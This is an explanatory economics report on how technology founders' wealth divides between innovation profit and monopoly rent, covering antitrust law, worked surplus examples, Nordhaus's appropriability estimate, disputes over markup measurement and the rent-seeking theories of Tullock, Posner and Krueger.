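# Rent-Seeking and Innovation as Sources of Technology Wealth: Market Power, Antitrust and the Incentives of Founders

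## Rent, innovation profit and monopoly: the basic ideas

The founder of a technology company can become rich in two ways. The company can offer something better or cheaper than buyers had before and earn extra profit on it until rivals catch up. Or it can control a market that rivals cannot enter and charge for access, whether or not it improves anything. Economists call the first kind of income innovation profit and the second monopoly rent, and most large technology fortunes contain some of each. This mixture complicates antitrust law, the law against cartels and monopolies (called competition law in most countries outside the United States), because a policy that removes rent may also remove an incentive to invent.

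In the early twentieth century, the Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter put innovation profit at the centre of his account of capitalism. In 1967 Gordon Tullock pointed out that people spend real resources to obtain wealth that already exists. The economist James Buchanan (2008) noted that the name for this, rent-seeking, entered economics only in the 1970s, though he thought the behaviour had always existed.

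### Rent, innovation profit and rent-seeking

Economic rent is income above what is needed to keep a person, asset or firm in its present use. CORE Econ's *Glossary*, part of a university textbook, defines it relative to the next best alternative. If an AI company pays an engineer $400,000 and her best other offer is $300,000, she earns a rent of $100,000. She has no monopoly and has harmed nobody, so the term does not imply wrongdoing. For a firm, the alternative is what its investors could have earned elsewhere, so only profit above that return is rent.

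Innovation profit is the part of this surplus that a firm earns, for a time, because it introduced something better or cheaper. An example is Apple's profit on the iPhone before comparable Android phones went on sale. Strictly speaking, this profit is also a rent, and CORE Econ lists "innovation rents", or Schumpeterian rents, alongside monopoly rents, which come from restricted competition. In arguments about technology wealth, "rent" on its own usually means the monopoly kind. Imitators compete innovation profit away, while monopoly rent lasts only if something keeps them out.

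*Mapping modern economic rents*, a paper in the *Cambridge Journal of Economics*, argues that economists have paid too little attention to separating "good" rents, which drive innovation and growth, from "bad" ones, which feed stagnation and inequality. CORE Econ's *A note to instructors* likewise treats rents as both a source of waste and a normal part of a healthy private economy, where they give people a reason to innovate or work hard. We therefore learn little from finding rent in a fortune unless we also know what the firm did to get it and why competition hasn't eliminated it.

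Rent-seeking is spending resources to capture existing value, or a protected position, instead of creating new value. High-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell shares within fractions of a second, can do either. Glode and Ordoñez, in *Technological Progress and Rent Seeking* (2025), contrast two uses of the same technology. A trading firm can make markets, standing ready to buy and sell so that investors can trade when they want to. It can also front-run, which means detecting an investor's large incoming buy order, buying the shares first and selling them to the investor at a slightly higher price. Front-running transfers money from the investor to the trading firm and creates almost no value.

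Glode and Ordoñez, following Tullock, point out that society loses nothing from the transfer itself. It loses what the engineers and computers used in the contest could have produced instead, and this loss grows with the effort firms put in. Their broad list of rent-seeking activities includes lobbying, lawsuits against wealthy defendants, and the imitation of rivals' innovations. Including imitation is debatable in a discussion of monopoly, because an imitator takes profit from the innovator but usually lowers the price for everyone else.

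### Market power, markups, concentration and network effects

Market power is the ability to hold price above cost, or quality below the competitive level, without losing most customers. Google's advertising technology business is a current example. Website publishers use Google's tools to auction their advertising space, and Montoya (2026), in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech*, describes how Google's auction rules let it overcharge publishers for the connection to advertisers. Publishers would have left if they had had an equally good exchange. When a service is free, as web search is, market power has to appear as lower quality, such as more advertisements on the page.

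The markup is the ratio of a product's price to the cost of producing one more unit. CORE Econ's *Unit 7 The firm and its customers* explains that a firm facing little competition has a high markup because a price rise drives away few of its customers. An app that sells for $5 and costs one cent to deliver has a markup of 500, but its maker may still be losing money if the app cost millions to develop. A high markup is therefore weak evidence of rent in industries like software, where nearly all the cost comes before the first sale.

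Concentration, meaning how far a market's sales belong to a few firms, is weaker evidence still. Nearly all smartphones run on operating systems from Apple or Google, but that high concentration alone does not show how hard the two compete. An essay from the libertarian Cato Institute reports that between 1997 and 2012 the 50 biggest firms increased their share of revenue in three quarters of the broad business sectors that the US Census Bureau tracks, but argues that no measure of concentration has a stable relation to competitive pressure. National chains brought shoppers large gains as they displaced small shops, while regulation keeps the funeral home market fragmented and shuts out cheaper entrants. Rent can also cause concentration. The essay argues that long copyright terms make a hit song or film so valuable that large companies form to hunt for hits.

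Network effects are the source of market power most specific to technology. A messaging app with one user is useless, and each person who joins makes it more useful to the others. The Cato Institute essay attributes the dominance and high returns of Microsoft, Google and Facebook to these effects. They are hard to classify because they do benefit users, and the founder who assembled the network created some of that benefit. But the same network protects the firm from a rival with a better app, since nobody wants to be the first to move to an empty one. CORE Econ calls this lock-in, meaning that the market is stuck with a technology even if its users think another is better.

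### A worked case: what monopoly moves and what it destroys

Suppose an online service has 100 possible customers, each of whom wants one subscription. The most eager customer would pay about $100, the next a dollar less, and so on. Demand is then P = 100 − Q, where P is the price and Q is the number of subscriptions sold. Serving each customer costs the supplier $40.

If many firms offer the service, they undercut one another until the price falls to 40, and 60 customers buy. Consumer surplus is the most buyers would have paid minus what they do pay. It ranges from 60 for the customer who values the service most to zero for the last customer to buy, so the total is ½ × 60 × 60 = 1,800.

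Now suppose one firm controls the service and charges everyone the same price. Its profit is the margin times the quantity, (P − 40) × Q, which equals (60 − Q) × Q. Profit is highest at 30 subscriptions, where it is 900; at 29 or 31 it is 899. The standard textbook method gives the same answer, since marginal revenue, 100 − 2Q, equals the cost of 40 when Q is 30. The price is 70 and the markup is 70/40, or 1.75.

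| | Competition | Monopoly | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 40 | 70 | +30 |
| Quantity | 60 | 30 | −30 |
| Consumer surplus | 1,800 | 450 | −1,350 |
| Profit | 0 | 900 | +900 |
| Total surplus | 1,800 | 1,350 | −450 |

Buyers lose 1,350 in total. Of this, 900 is a transfer from buyers to the firm's owner, because the 30 customers who still subscribe each pay 30 more than before. The rest of the loss falls on the other 30 customers, who value the service at between 40 and 70. They would pay more than it costs to serve them, but they go without at a price of 70. Nobody receives the gains they forgo, ½ × 30 × 30 = 450, which economists call the deadweight loss.

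Two qualifications matter for technology firms. The 900 is a pure transfer only if the firm spent nothing on winning or defending its position, because spending on lawyers and lobbyists uses up part of it. The deadweight loss arises because the firm charges everyone the same price. A firm with enough data to charge each customer exactly what the service is worth to them would serve all 60 customers, cause no deadweight loss, and keep the entire 1,800.

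A deeper objection is that the competitive market used for comparison in the table may be the wrong alternative. Suppose that nobody offered the service until this firm invented it. Without the firm, there would have been no sales at all. At a price of 70, buyers are 450 better off than they were, the firm is 900 better off, and society has gained 1,350 less the cost of development. The innovator's share of the total benefit, which economists call appropriability, is two thirds. The same price and profit can therefore mean a harm of 450 or a gain of 1,350 before development costs, depending on whether others would have supplied the service by now. The case for a gain gets weaker with every year in which they could have.

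### Both kinds of income in one firm

A small change to the example shows how a single firm comes to earn both. Suppose rivals also offer the service, but with an older method that costs them 55 per customer. The innovator, whose cost is 40, can charge just under 55 and take the whole market. It sells about 45 subscriptions and makes about 15 × 45 = 675, all of it innovation profit, which lasts until the rivals learn the new method.

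Then the firm signs exclusive contracts with every distributor, and its rivals can no longer reach customers. Without that competition, the firm raises its price from 55 to 70, and its profit rises to 900. The extra 225 is monopoly rent. Buyers lose 562.50 in surplus, more than the firm gains, because some of them stop subscribing. The company's accounts show the total profit of 900 but not how much of it is monopoly rent. To work that out, an outsider would have to know what price the excluded rivals would have forced on the firm, and nobody observes that price. This is much of the reason it is difficult to sort real fortunes into earned and unearned parts.

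### Why founders' shares price future profit from any source

Founders usually get rich from equity, not salary. They own a large part of the company from when it is worth almost nothing, and the market value of those shares makes up most of their wealth. CORE Econ defines a share's fundamental value as its value based on anticipated future earnings and the level of risk. In its simplest form, a company's value is the sum of its expected yearly profits, each divided by (1 + r) once for every year of waiting, where r is the return investors demand.

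By that formula, with r at 10 per cent, a company earning the monopolist's 900 a year is worth 900/0.10 = 9,000 if investors expect the profit to last for ever, and a founder with a fifth of the shares holds 1,800. If they expect imitators to end the profit after five years, the company is worth about 3,410 and the founder's stake about 680. The product is identical in both cases. Keeping imitators away after the fifth year therefore adds about 1,120 to the founder's wealth, more than the 680 from the first five years. A shareholder's only financial reason to care whether profit comes from invention or exclusion is that the risks differ, since a rival may copy the invention and a court may forbid the exclusion.

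A founder's wealth can depend heavily on a legal decision, as the case of Alphabet, Google's parent company, shows. In September 2025 a federal judge, Amit Mehta, declined to break the company up after an earlier ruling that its search engine was an illegal monopoly. He let it keep its Chrome browser and Android operating system but barred certain exclusive contracts. The shares rose more than 9 per cent the next day, adding about $210 billion to the company's value, according to Reuters' *Alphabet shares surge after dodging antitrust breakup bullet* (2025). A holder of one per cent of the company gained some $2 billion. The jump does not measure monopoly rent, since a forced sale might also have destroyed useful links between the products, and investors dislike uncertainty. The longer-term rise is harder to interpret. ABC News' *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business* (2026)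 reported that by September 2026 the shares had risen 45 per cent since Mehta's decision, but AI had also lifted the company in that time.

### What US antitrust law forbids

The three main US federal antitrust statutes are the Sherman Act of 1890 and the Clayton Act and Federal Trade Commission Act, both of 1914. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares enforcement with the Department of Justice, says the statutes aim to protect the process of competition for the benefit of consumers, though some reformers want the law to have broader aims. The statutes cover three kinds of conduct relevant to this report.

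The first is agreement between firms. The Sherman Act bans contracts and conspiracies that restrain trade, though courts read this as covering only unreasonable restraints. Some agreements are illegal whatever the justification. If two cloud-computing companies agreed to fix their prices, they could not defend themselves by arguing that the prices were fair, and their executives could face up to ten years in prison.

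The Clayton Act prohibits mergers and acquisitions whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition". Since 1976 companies planning large deals have had to notify the government in advance. The Clayton Act also lets private parties sue for three times the damage they suffered.

The third is monopolization, under section 2 of the Sherman Act. US law does not forbid monopoly itself, though the worked case might suggest otherwise. According to the FTC, a company may charge high prices as a monopolist, and it breaks the law only if it gains or keeps its monopoly by unreasonable methods. Under the Supreme Court's test in *Grinnell* (1966), a firm is liable if it has monopoly power and wilfully acquired or maintained that power, as distinct from growing through "a superior product, business acumen, or historic accident". *Competition And Monopoly*, a Department of Justice report that was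 withdrawn in 2009 but whose case law still stands, traces the idea to a ruling on the aluminium producer Alcoa, in which Judge Learned Hand wrote that a competitor who has been urged to compete "must not be turned upon when he wins".

No fixed market share makes a firm a monopoly. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Distinction Between Monopoly and Monopolization in Antitrust Law*, the Alcoa court thought 90 per cent enough, 60 or 64 per cent doubtful and 33 per cent certainly too little. The result also depends heavily on how the court defines the market. For example, an advertising exchange can look dominant among exchanges but small within advertising as a whole.

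In the worked case, these rules allow an inventor who is alone in the market to charge 70, even though this causes a deadweight loss of 450. In the version with rivals, the 675 that came from lower costs is legal, but the exclusive contracts behind the other 225 may be illegal. The reasoning is partly about incentives. In the *Trinko* case of 2004, Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that the chance to charge monopoly prices for a time encourages the risk-taking behind innovation, an economic claim that Baker (2008) calls controversial.

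The line is difficult to apply. Francis, in *Making Sense of Monopolization*, objects that the *Grinnell* wording makes no sense as a test because virtually every business wilfully tries to take customers from its competitors, often with a superior product. The Department of Justice report quotes Judge Frank Easterbrook's remark that "competitive and exclusionary conduct look alike". For example, an exclusive contract can encourage a distributor to invest in a product while also closing that distributor to other suppliers.

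When a firm loses such a case, the court must choose a remedy. A structural remedy changes who owns what, as when the Justice Department and 17 states asked a court to make Google sell its advertising exchange, AdX, and its server for publishers, DFP. A behavioural remedy changes conduct but not ownership. Judge Leonie Brinkema chose a behavioural remedy for Google in September 2026, although the European Commission had held that only a sale would fix the same conduct, as Constantin (2026) reported in *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange*.

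## How much of a technology fortune is captured and how much created

In the last section's example, an inventor with no rivals kept two thirds of the total benefit from a new service. Real innovators seem to keep far less. The Yale economist William Nordhaus (2004), in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, estimated that American innovators kept about 2.2 per cent of the surplus from their innovations between 1948 and 2001, while buyers got nearly all the rest through lower prices. The blogger Tim Worstall, quoted by Econlib (2004), concluded that entrepreneurs were getting "a raw deal". But Nordhaus's figure is a share of society's gain and does not show how founders came by their wealth. A founder could keep 2 per cent of an invention's value to society and still owe most of a fortune to monopoly.

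### Nordhaus's calculation

Nordhaus counts as innovation profit only what remains after the innovator has recovered the cost of research and earned a normal return for the risk. His result depends mainly on two numbers. He puts the innovator's share of the cost saving at about 7 per cent in the first year, and he assumes that this share shrinks by 20 per cent a year as patents expire and rivals copy the invention or improve on it. After ten years the innovator keeps less than 1 per cent of the saving, while society still enjoys all of it.

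Suppose an invention saves the economy $100 million in its first year. Nordhaus assumes that the economy grows at 3 per cent a year and discounts future profits at 10 per cent. If the saving grows with the economy, it is worth 100/(0.10 − 0.03) today, or about $1,430 million. The innovator's profit starts at $7 million and grows at the same rate, but it also erodes by 20 per cent a year, so it is worth 7/(0.10 − 0.03 + 0.20), or about $26 million, which is 1.8 per cent of the total. Nordhaus reports 2.2 per cent, with a range of 1.3 to 3.3 per cent, but doesn't show the calculation. Rounding may explain the gap, since his eight main estimates of the first-year share average 8.3 per cent, and replacing 7 with 8.3 in the formula gives 2.2 per cent.

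Nordhaus estimated the first-year share from a regression on data for American nonfarm business. He asked how much the profit margin (income from property divided by total costs) rose when productivity grew faster. In one version, an extra percentage point of productivity growth was associated with a margin 0.39 points higher. If innovation profits erode at 20 per cent a year, they last about five years on average, so the margin at any moment contains roughly five years' worth of retained savings. The first-year share is then 0.39/5, or 7.8 per cent.

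In symbols, the steady innovation-profit margin is αh/(λ − h), where α is the first-year share, λ the rate of erosion and h the growth rate of productivity. With α at 7 per cent, λ at 20 per cent and h at 1.3 per cent, it comes to about half a per cent of output. (The paper misprints the derivative of this formula, with h where λ belongs, but its published estimates do not depend on the misprint.)

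Nordhaus took the 20 per cent erosion rate from studies of patent renewals, which show how soon owners stop thinking a patent worth its fee, and he noted that published rates run from 10 to 25 per cent. When he tried to estimate the rate from his own data, it came out negative, which makes no sense. The uncertainty has a limited effect on the innovator's share of the lifetime gain, because a faster assumed erosion also raises the estimated first-year share. In the version above, raising the erosion rate from 10 to 40 per cent a year increases the first-year share from 3.9 to 15.7 per cent, but the share of the lifetime gain only from 1.6 to 2.3 per cent.

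The result is much more sensitive to the assumption that no one else would ever have made the invention. If a rival would have invented it two years later, the innovator's contribution is two years of savings, worth about $187 million in the example. The same $26 million of profit is then 14 per cent of the contribution.

### Why the average says little about a dominant firm

Nordhaus estimated that innovation profit made up 3.8 per cent of all corporate profits over the period. His regression picks up only profit that rises and falls with productivity growth. Profit from a monopoly margin that stays the same every year goes into the constant term, which he does not count as innovation profit. The other 96 per cent therefore contains both the normal return on capital and any monopoly rent. His method does not separate the two, so the low estimate is compatible with a lot of monopoly profit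 or with none.

The average also covers very different industries. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004), a summary of the paper, contrasts weather forecasting, where the knowledge is public and users get the whole gain, with pharmaceuticals, where strong patents may let producers keep a large part of it. Founders of dominant technology firms are also a selected group, since we know of them because they kept an unusual amount.

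Just after the dot-com crash, Nordhaus applied his estimate to technology companies. He calculated that a sudden acceleration of productivity in computing, software and communications could have justified a $5.8 trillion rise in their value, close to the actual rise between 1995 and 2000, only if entrepreneurs kept most of the gains. (He gives the share as 90 per cent in the text and as half in a footnote.) If they kept 7 per cent, the justified rise was $410 billion. He expected profits to stay low because entry was easy and information was cheap to copy. He was right about the many start-ups that failed, but he gave little weight to the protection that network effects provide.

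Nordhaus's figures also miss the gains that American innovations bring abroad, while foreign innovations raise American productivity without adding to American profits. He could not say which way this biases the result. Price indexes may also miss the value of new products, especially those that are free to users, such as search engines. Econlib suggested a range instead of a single number. It seems safe to say that innovators as a group keep a small part of the gains, but the 2.2 per cent figure is too precise and is unsuitable for individual companies such as Google or Nvidia.

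### Monopoly wealth and rising markups

The economist Mordecai Kurz starts instead with what investors will pay for a company. He calls the part of its market value that exceeds the capital it employs "monopoly wealth". If the company worth 9,000 in the last section used capital worth 2,000, its monopoly wealth would be 7,000. Janeway (2024), reviewing Kurz's book *The Market Power of Technology*, describes how an innovation gives a firm market power, and how the firm invests the resulting monopoly profits in entrenching and extending that power. General Electric kept its position this way for a century from the 1890s. Kurz distinguishes such lawful monopolies, which rest on innovation, from illegal conspiracies to restrain trade. Kurz (2026) argues that rising concentration increases inequality.

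Kurz's account of how innovation profit turns into monopoly rent is more useful here than his measure of monopoly wealth. The measure includes an inventor's profit from the first day, before any rival has had time to respond. It also includes assets missing from company accounts, since American accounting rules treat most research as a current expense. And it rises whenever investors become more hopeful, so a start-up with no customers and a high valuation would be counted as having a great deal of monopoly wealth.

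A second approach estimates markups. The best-known figures come from De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger (2020), in *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications*. Company accounts do not report the cost of producing one more unit, so the economists inferred it. If a firm chooses its inputs to minimise cost, then

markup = output elasticity × (sales / spending on a variable input).

The output elasticity is the percentage by which output rises when the firm uses 1 per cent more of the input. The input used here is "cost of goods sold", the accounting item for the direct costs of production. A manufacturer with sales of 100, direct costs of 70 and an elasticity of 0.85 has a markup of about 1.21. A software company with the same sales and elasticity but direct costs of 25 has a markup of 3.4.

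De Loecker and colleagues estimate that the average markup of listed American firms, weighted by sales, rose from 21 per cent above cost in 1980 to 61 per cent in 2016. The median did not change. The rise came from firms that already had high markups, which raised them further and took a larger share of sales. Fixed costs such as research cannot explain the whole rise, since they report that the average profit rate also rose, from 1 to 8 per cent.

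### The dispute over the markup estimates

Benkard, Miller and Yurukoglu (2026), in a comment on *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications*, examined the original code and found that it dropped 27 per cent of the available observations, which the article did not mention. Most of the dropped firms had not reported selling and administrative expenses separately, which accounting rules do not require. Ford, Citigroup and UPS, for example, have not consistently done so. The dropped firms tend to have lower markups than the others, and the gap has widened over time, so leaving them out makes the average markup rise faster.

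The average still reaches about the same level in 2016 when the missing firms are restored, but nearly all of the increase comes from finance and insurance. Financial firms count interest received as sales but usually do not count interest paid as a direct cost, so the method gives absurd results for some of them. The estimated markup of Fannie Mae, the mortgage company, goes from 267 per cent in 2011 to 2,130 per cent in 2016. Without the financial sector, the average markup rises from just under 1.30 in the mid-1980s to about 1.35.

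De Loecker and colleagues replied that a few small pharmaceutical firms with high costs and hardly any sales had distorted the new results. Benkard and colleagues then removed the whole industry and got nearly the same answer. Their argument is stronger on this point, and the claim that market power rose steadily in every sector now looks weak.

The wider question is still open. Mastantuno's *Revisiting the Cost Accounting Approach* (2024) uses a simpler method and finds that American markups have risen. De Loecker and Eeckhout also maintain that markups have risen in their survey of the field, *The Macroeconomics of Market Power*. *Micro and Macro Perspectives on Production-Based Markups* (2026), another survey, reports sharp rises in some cases and none in others, and asks researchers to be more open about how much of the variation may reflect technology. Any change in how firms produce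 that the elasticity fails to capture will show up as a change in markup. For example, a company that replaces clerks, whose wages are a direct cost, with software it developed years ago will seem to have gained market power.

For technology fortunes, the highest markups matter more than the average, and there is more agreement about them. Benkard and colleagues also find that the highest markups have risen, though by about half as much as in the original article, and that sales have moved towards the firms that charge them. Neither finding shows how a particular firm came to charge a high markup or gain sales. Network Law Review's *Rising Market Power* makes the same point about the whole approach, which gives a view of the economy but less insight into specific firms, markets and causes.

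### Superstar firms

The main alternative to weakening competition as an explanation is that the most efficient firms, which economists call superstar firms, grew. A company with better software or logistics has lower costs, so it can win customers by charging less than its rivals and still have a higher markup. Suppose one group of firms has a markup of 1.2 and another a markup of 2.0. If the second group's share of sales goes from 10 to 40 per cent, the average markup rises from 1.28 to 1.52, although no firm has raised its own.

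The data fit this account fairly well. In the original estimates, about two thirds of the rise came from such shifts in sales and a third from higher markups within firms. When Benkard and colleagues restored the missing firms and left out finance, markups within firms fell, and the shift in sales accounted for more than the whole increase. If existing firms had been using weaker antitrust enforcement to raise their prices, markups within firms would probably have risen.

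A shift in sales towards high-markup firms doesn't show that the fortunes of superstar founders consist of innovation profit. The data show the same shift whether customers move to a firm because it is better or because it has bought its closest rival or tied up the distributors. Benkard and colleagues accept that their result could reflect a move towards technologies that need more capital or a move towards new markets with less competition. Efficiency also explains how a firm became large better than it explains why it stays large. In Kurz's account, monopolies normally start as superstars.

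Evidence on concentration does not settle the question either. *The Myth of Declining Competition* (2026), from ITIF, a Washington think tank, cites research that finds low or falling concentration when economists define markets narrowly, and even lower concentration when they count imports. The Sling's *A Celebration of Concentration* replies that customers face rising prices and one or two dominant firms for everything from airline tickets to video streaming. Higher prices can have other causes, and competition from imports has little bearing on search engines or app stores.

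### From markups to the wealth of the top 1 per cent

*Market Power, Growth, and Wealth Inequality* (Impullitti and Rendahl, 2026) uses a model of the whole economy to examine whether market power, even if it has grown, made the rich richer, and finds that it did. In the 2025 version, higher barriers to entry drive the result. With fewer entrants, firms charge higher markups and earn more profit, so their shares are worth more. Weaker competition also slows innovation and growth. The return on wealth therefore rises relative to economic growth, which changes how much people save at different levels of wealth. The 2026 version attributes almost all of the increase in wealth concentration to changes in saving by the top 1 per cent. Most households end up worse off, and the 2025 version finds gains only for the top 1 per cent, especially the top 0.1 per cent.

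The model accounts for a substantial part of the observed rise in both markups and wealth concentration. This shows that barriers to entry could have caused both, but not that they did. The result also depends on how markups are measured, which is disputed. If the average markup outside finance rose only from 1.30 to 1.35, there is much less of an increase to explain, and a smaller fall in competition would presumably raise top wealth by less.

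Ebrahimian and Ljungqvist (2026), in *Private Innovation and Wealth Inequality*, offer an explanation based on who can own innovative companies, which does not require competition to have weakened. Anyone can buy shares in a listed firm, but the wealthy own most of the equity in private firms, with the top 1 per cent holding more than half.

Innovation rents can be estimated as the value of patents minus spending on research and development. A listed company's patent is valued by how the company's share price moves when it receives the patent. Private companies have no share price, so the value of their patents is estimated from characteristics such as how often later patents cite them. By this measure, private firms' share of innovation rents rose from 16.5 per cent in 1979 to 38.9 per cent in 2015. Their share of the number of patents stayed at about 30 per cent, but their patents became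 more valuable relative to those of listed firms.

In their model, only people in the top 1 per cent receive the private firms' rents, which gives them an additional yearly return of

(1 − tax rate) × private share × (innovation rents / total wealth) / top 1 per cent's share of wealth.

With a tax rate of 20 per cent, a private share of 39 per cent, innovation rents of 2.25 per cent of wealth a year and a top share of 36 per cent, all roughly in line with their data, the additional return is about 2 percentage points a year. That is enough to double a fortune relative to everyone else's in 35 years.

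Between 1979 and 2015, the top 1 per cent's share of American wealth rose by 12.6 points, from 23.2 to 35.8 per cent. Ebrahimian and Ljungqvist's model produces a rise of 8.8 points, but only 1 point if everyone earns the same return. If the private firms' share of innovation rents had stayed at its 1979 level, the rise would have been 4.1 points. The 8.8-point result shrinks to 6.4 when they give the rest of the top 10 per cent partial access, and to 6.5 when they reduce the estimated value of private patents and change their assumption about research costs. From these results, they conclude that exclusive access explains between half and two thirds of the rise.

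There are two reasons to be cautious about applying this to founders. First, in the model the extra return goes to people who are already rich, which fits a venture capital investor better than a student who starts a company, and no American data show who invests in the private firms that create these rents. Second, "innovation rents" in this sense may include a good deal of monopoly profit. A new patent raises the share price if investors expect more profit, whether from a better product or from a rival being forced out of the market.

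A comparison with Nordhaus suggests that the definition matters a great deal. Total wealth is about five times national income, so innovation rents of 2.25 per cent of wealth are around 11 per cent of national income a year. Nordhaus's innovation profit was about half a per cent of output, roughly a twentieth of that. The first figure is the value of all future profits from a year's new patents and the second is the profit earned within a year, but in a steady economy they should be of similar size. Part of the gap may be profit that patent owners take from competitors. Such profit raises the value of a patent without raising productivity, so only the patent-based method would count it.

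### Owners who work

Some business profit is pay for the owner's work. Tax records linking 11 million American firms to their owners show that most people with top incomes work for them, and that many receive that income as profit from a business they run. When such an owner retires or dies early, the firm's profit falls by three quarters on average. This suggests that about three quarters of private business profit at the top of the income distribution is a return to the owner's skill, effort and contacts.

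These owners mostly run mid-sized firms in skilled trades and professions. Unlike a dominant platform, a consultancy may lose its clients when its founder leaves. Larry Page and Sergey Brin stopped running Alphabet in 2019 and have become much richer since. Their earlier work may explain a large part of that gain, since they built the company that others now run. Still, profit that continues without the founder must come from something the company owns, such as its technology, user network or contracts.

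### Billionaire wealth in 2026

The largest fortunes have grown quickly since the period that most of these studies cover. Gioino (2026), in *There are fewer than 4,000 billionaires worldwide*, cites an estimate by the data company Altrata that the world's billionaires hold a record $15.1 trillion. Twenty-nine people with more than $50 billion each hold 27.2 per cent of it. In 2017 only ten people had that much, and they held 7.2 per cent of all billionaire wealth. By 2023 the group's share was 16.3 per cent. Most of the best-known members of this group, including Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos, Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang, made their money in technology.

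Altrata's research director, Maeen Shaban, considers AI the main cause of the recent rise. Among the 150 listed companies that hold the most billionaire wealth, his team compared those that had invested meaningfully in AI since 2023 with those that had not. The AI investors outgrew the others by 23 per cent in market value over 2024 and 2025. Shaban warned against treating the number as precise, because some of the companies build AI and others only use it to cut costs. Successful companies may also have had more money to invest in AI in the first place.

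These gains mostly reflect profits that investors expect from AI. Several of the companies developing it still make losses, so nobody can yet say how much of the new wealth will turn out to be innovation profit. If imitators catch up as fast as Nordhaus assumed, much of that wealth may disappear.

### Splitting a founder's stake

Suppose a company earns $900 million a year above the normal return on its capital, and its founder owns a fifth of the shares. Suppose also that we know what it would earn in other circumstances, which in reality nobody does. Its better product alone would earn $400 million of that excess. Network effects add $300 million, and exclusive contracts that keep rivals away from distributors add the last $200 million.

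The founder's wealth depends on how long each kind of profit lasts. If a profit shrinks by a fixed percentage each year, its present value is the first year's profit divided by the sum of the discount rate and the rate of shrinkage. The discount rate is assumed to be 10 per cent. Innovation profit shrinks at Nordhaus's 20 per cent a year, so it is worth 400/0.30, or $1,333 million. Profit from the network shrinks at only 5 per cent a year, so it is worth 300/0.15, or $2,000 million. Profit from the contracts lasts until a court forbids them. If the chance of that is 10 per cent each year, this profit is worth 200/0.20, or $1,000 million. The founder's fifth of the total is $867 million.

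| Assumptions | Innovation profit ($m) | Network-effect rent ($m) | Rent from exclusion ($m) | Founder's total ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 267 (31%) | 400 (46%) | 200 (23%) | 867 |
| Innovation profit erodes at 5% a year | 533 (47%) | 400 (35%) | 200 (18%) | 1,133 |
| The contracts built half of the network | 267 (31%) | 200 (23%) | 400 (46%) | 867 |
| A court ends the contracts at once | 267 (40%) | 400 (60%) | 0 | 667 |

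Innovation brings in 44 per cent of this year's profit but makes up only 31 per cent of the founder's wealth, because competitors erode that part of the profit fastest. If the company keeps inventing, so that its lead shrinks by only 5 per cent a year, innovation becomes the largest source of that wealth. People who disagree about whether a founder's fortune is mostly earned or mostly rent may therefore agree about the company's current profit and differ only on how soon others could match its product.

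The third row assumes a different history for the company but the same finances. If half of the users joined because the contracts put the service in front of them, half of the network-effect rent comes from exclusion. The founder's credit for the other half depends on whether another network would have grown in place of this one, and how good it would have been.

The division of profit also depends on the order in which an economist adds its sources. A contract that makes a service the default on every phone is worth more if users find it hard to leave later, so adding the contracts before the network would credit less of the profit to the contracts and more to the network. A court order that ends the contracts can supply some of the missing evidence. If users stay once rivals can reach them on equal terms, the product or the network was keeping them. If many leave, more of the founder's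 stake came from exclusion than the accounts indicated.

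## How the chance of rents draws effort away from production

In the first section's worked example, spending on lawyers and lobbyists could use up part of the monopolist's profit of 900. Other firms probably wanted the same monopoly, and the winner's accounts do not include what they spent trying to get it.

### Why monopoly looked cheap

Gordon Tullock came to this argument because estimates of the losses from monopoly were puzzlingly small. In 1954 the economist Arnold Harberger estimated that the deadweight loss from monopoly in the United States was less than a tenth of 1 per cent of national product. Others got similarly small figures, even though economists had denounced monopoly for decades. Harvey Leibenstein suggested in 1966 that the real cost came from firms sheltered from competition, which became slack and let their expenses rise.

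In *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept*, Tullock (2003) recalls doubting that monopolists pass up profits, since an owner can spend a dollar of monopoly profit like any other dollar. He proposed that monopolists report low profits because they have already spent the money on getting and defending the monopoly. A firm will spend $99 to drive out its rivals if it can then earn $100, although proper accounts will show a profit of only $1. He compared this with theft. A burglary moves wealth from one person to another, but the time burglars spend planning and the money householders spend on locks produce nothing.

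In *The Social Costs of Monopoly and Regulation*, Posner (1974) turned the argument into a way to measure the loss. He assumed that firms compete for monopolies as they compete for anything else and keep spending until the expected gain is zero, so the whole monopoly profit becomes a cost to society. In the worked case, adding the profit of 900 to the deadweight loss of 450 gives a total loss of 1,350, three times the deadweight loss. The ratio is far higher for small price rises. If a cartel raises prices by 5 per cent, the deadweight loss may be only a fortieth of the extra profit.

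Posner's assumptions reverse a point from the first section. A firm that charges each customer exactly what the service is worth to them causes no deadweight loss and earns 1,800. On those assumptions, firms would spend 1,800 to get into that position, so society would lose more than it does from an ordinary monopoly.

Airline regulation kept fares about 66 per cent above the competitive level, and Posner put its cost at some 20 per cent of the industry's revenue. He estimated the cost of regulated prices across the economy at 1.7 per cent of national product, compared with 0.6 per cent for monopoly in manufacturing and mining, where antitrust law prohibited open collusion. He called these estimates crude, and they rest on his assumption that firms spend as much pursuing monopoly profits as those profits are worth.

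If firms spend all the expected profit from a monopoly on obtaining it, then on average monopoly makes nobody rich. Posner therefore rejected an estimate that monopoly explained much of American wealth inequality. But his own example shows how it can make a few people very rich. Ten firms have an equal chance of a monopoly worth $1 million, and each spends $100,000 seeking it. One ends up $900,000 ahead and the other nine lose $100,000 each. A list of billionaires includes only the winners of such contests. The cost of seeking monopoly is therefore hard to see, since the losers bear most of it.

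### Import licences in India and Turkey

Krueger coined the term "rent-seeking" in *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society* (1974), having reached the same idea independently by studying import controls. When a government limits imports, foreign goods sell at home for much more than they cost abroad, and whoever holds an import licence keeps the difference. What businesses did to obtain licences depended on how officials handed them out. If factories received licences for materials in proportion to their capacity, owners built new capacity while their existing machines stood idle. If every wholesaler who applied got a share, too many small wholesalers went into business. If officials chose as they liked, firms moved to the capital or hired the officials' relatives.

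Krueger argued that bribes keep people from productive work as well as transferring money. When government posts bring in bribes, people spend years on the degrees that qualify them for a post, or remain unemployed while they wait for one.

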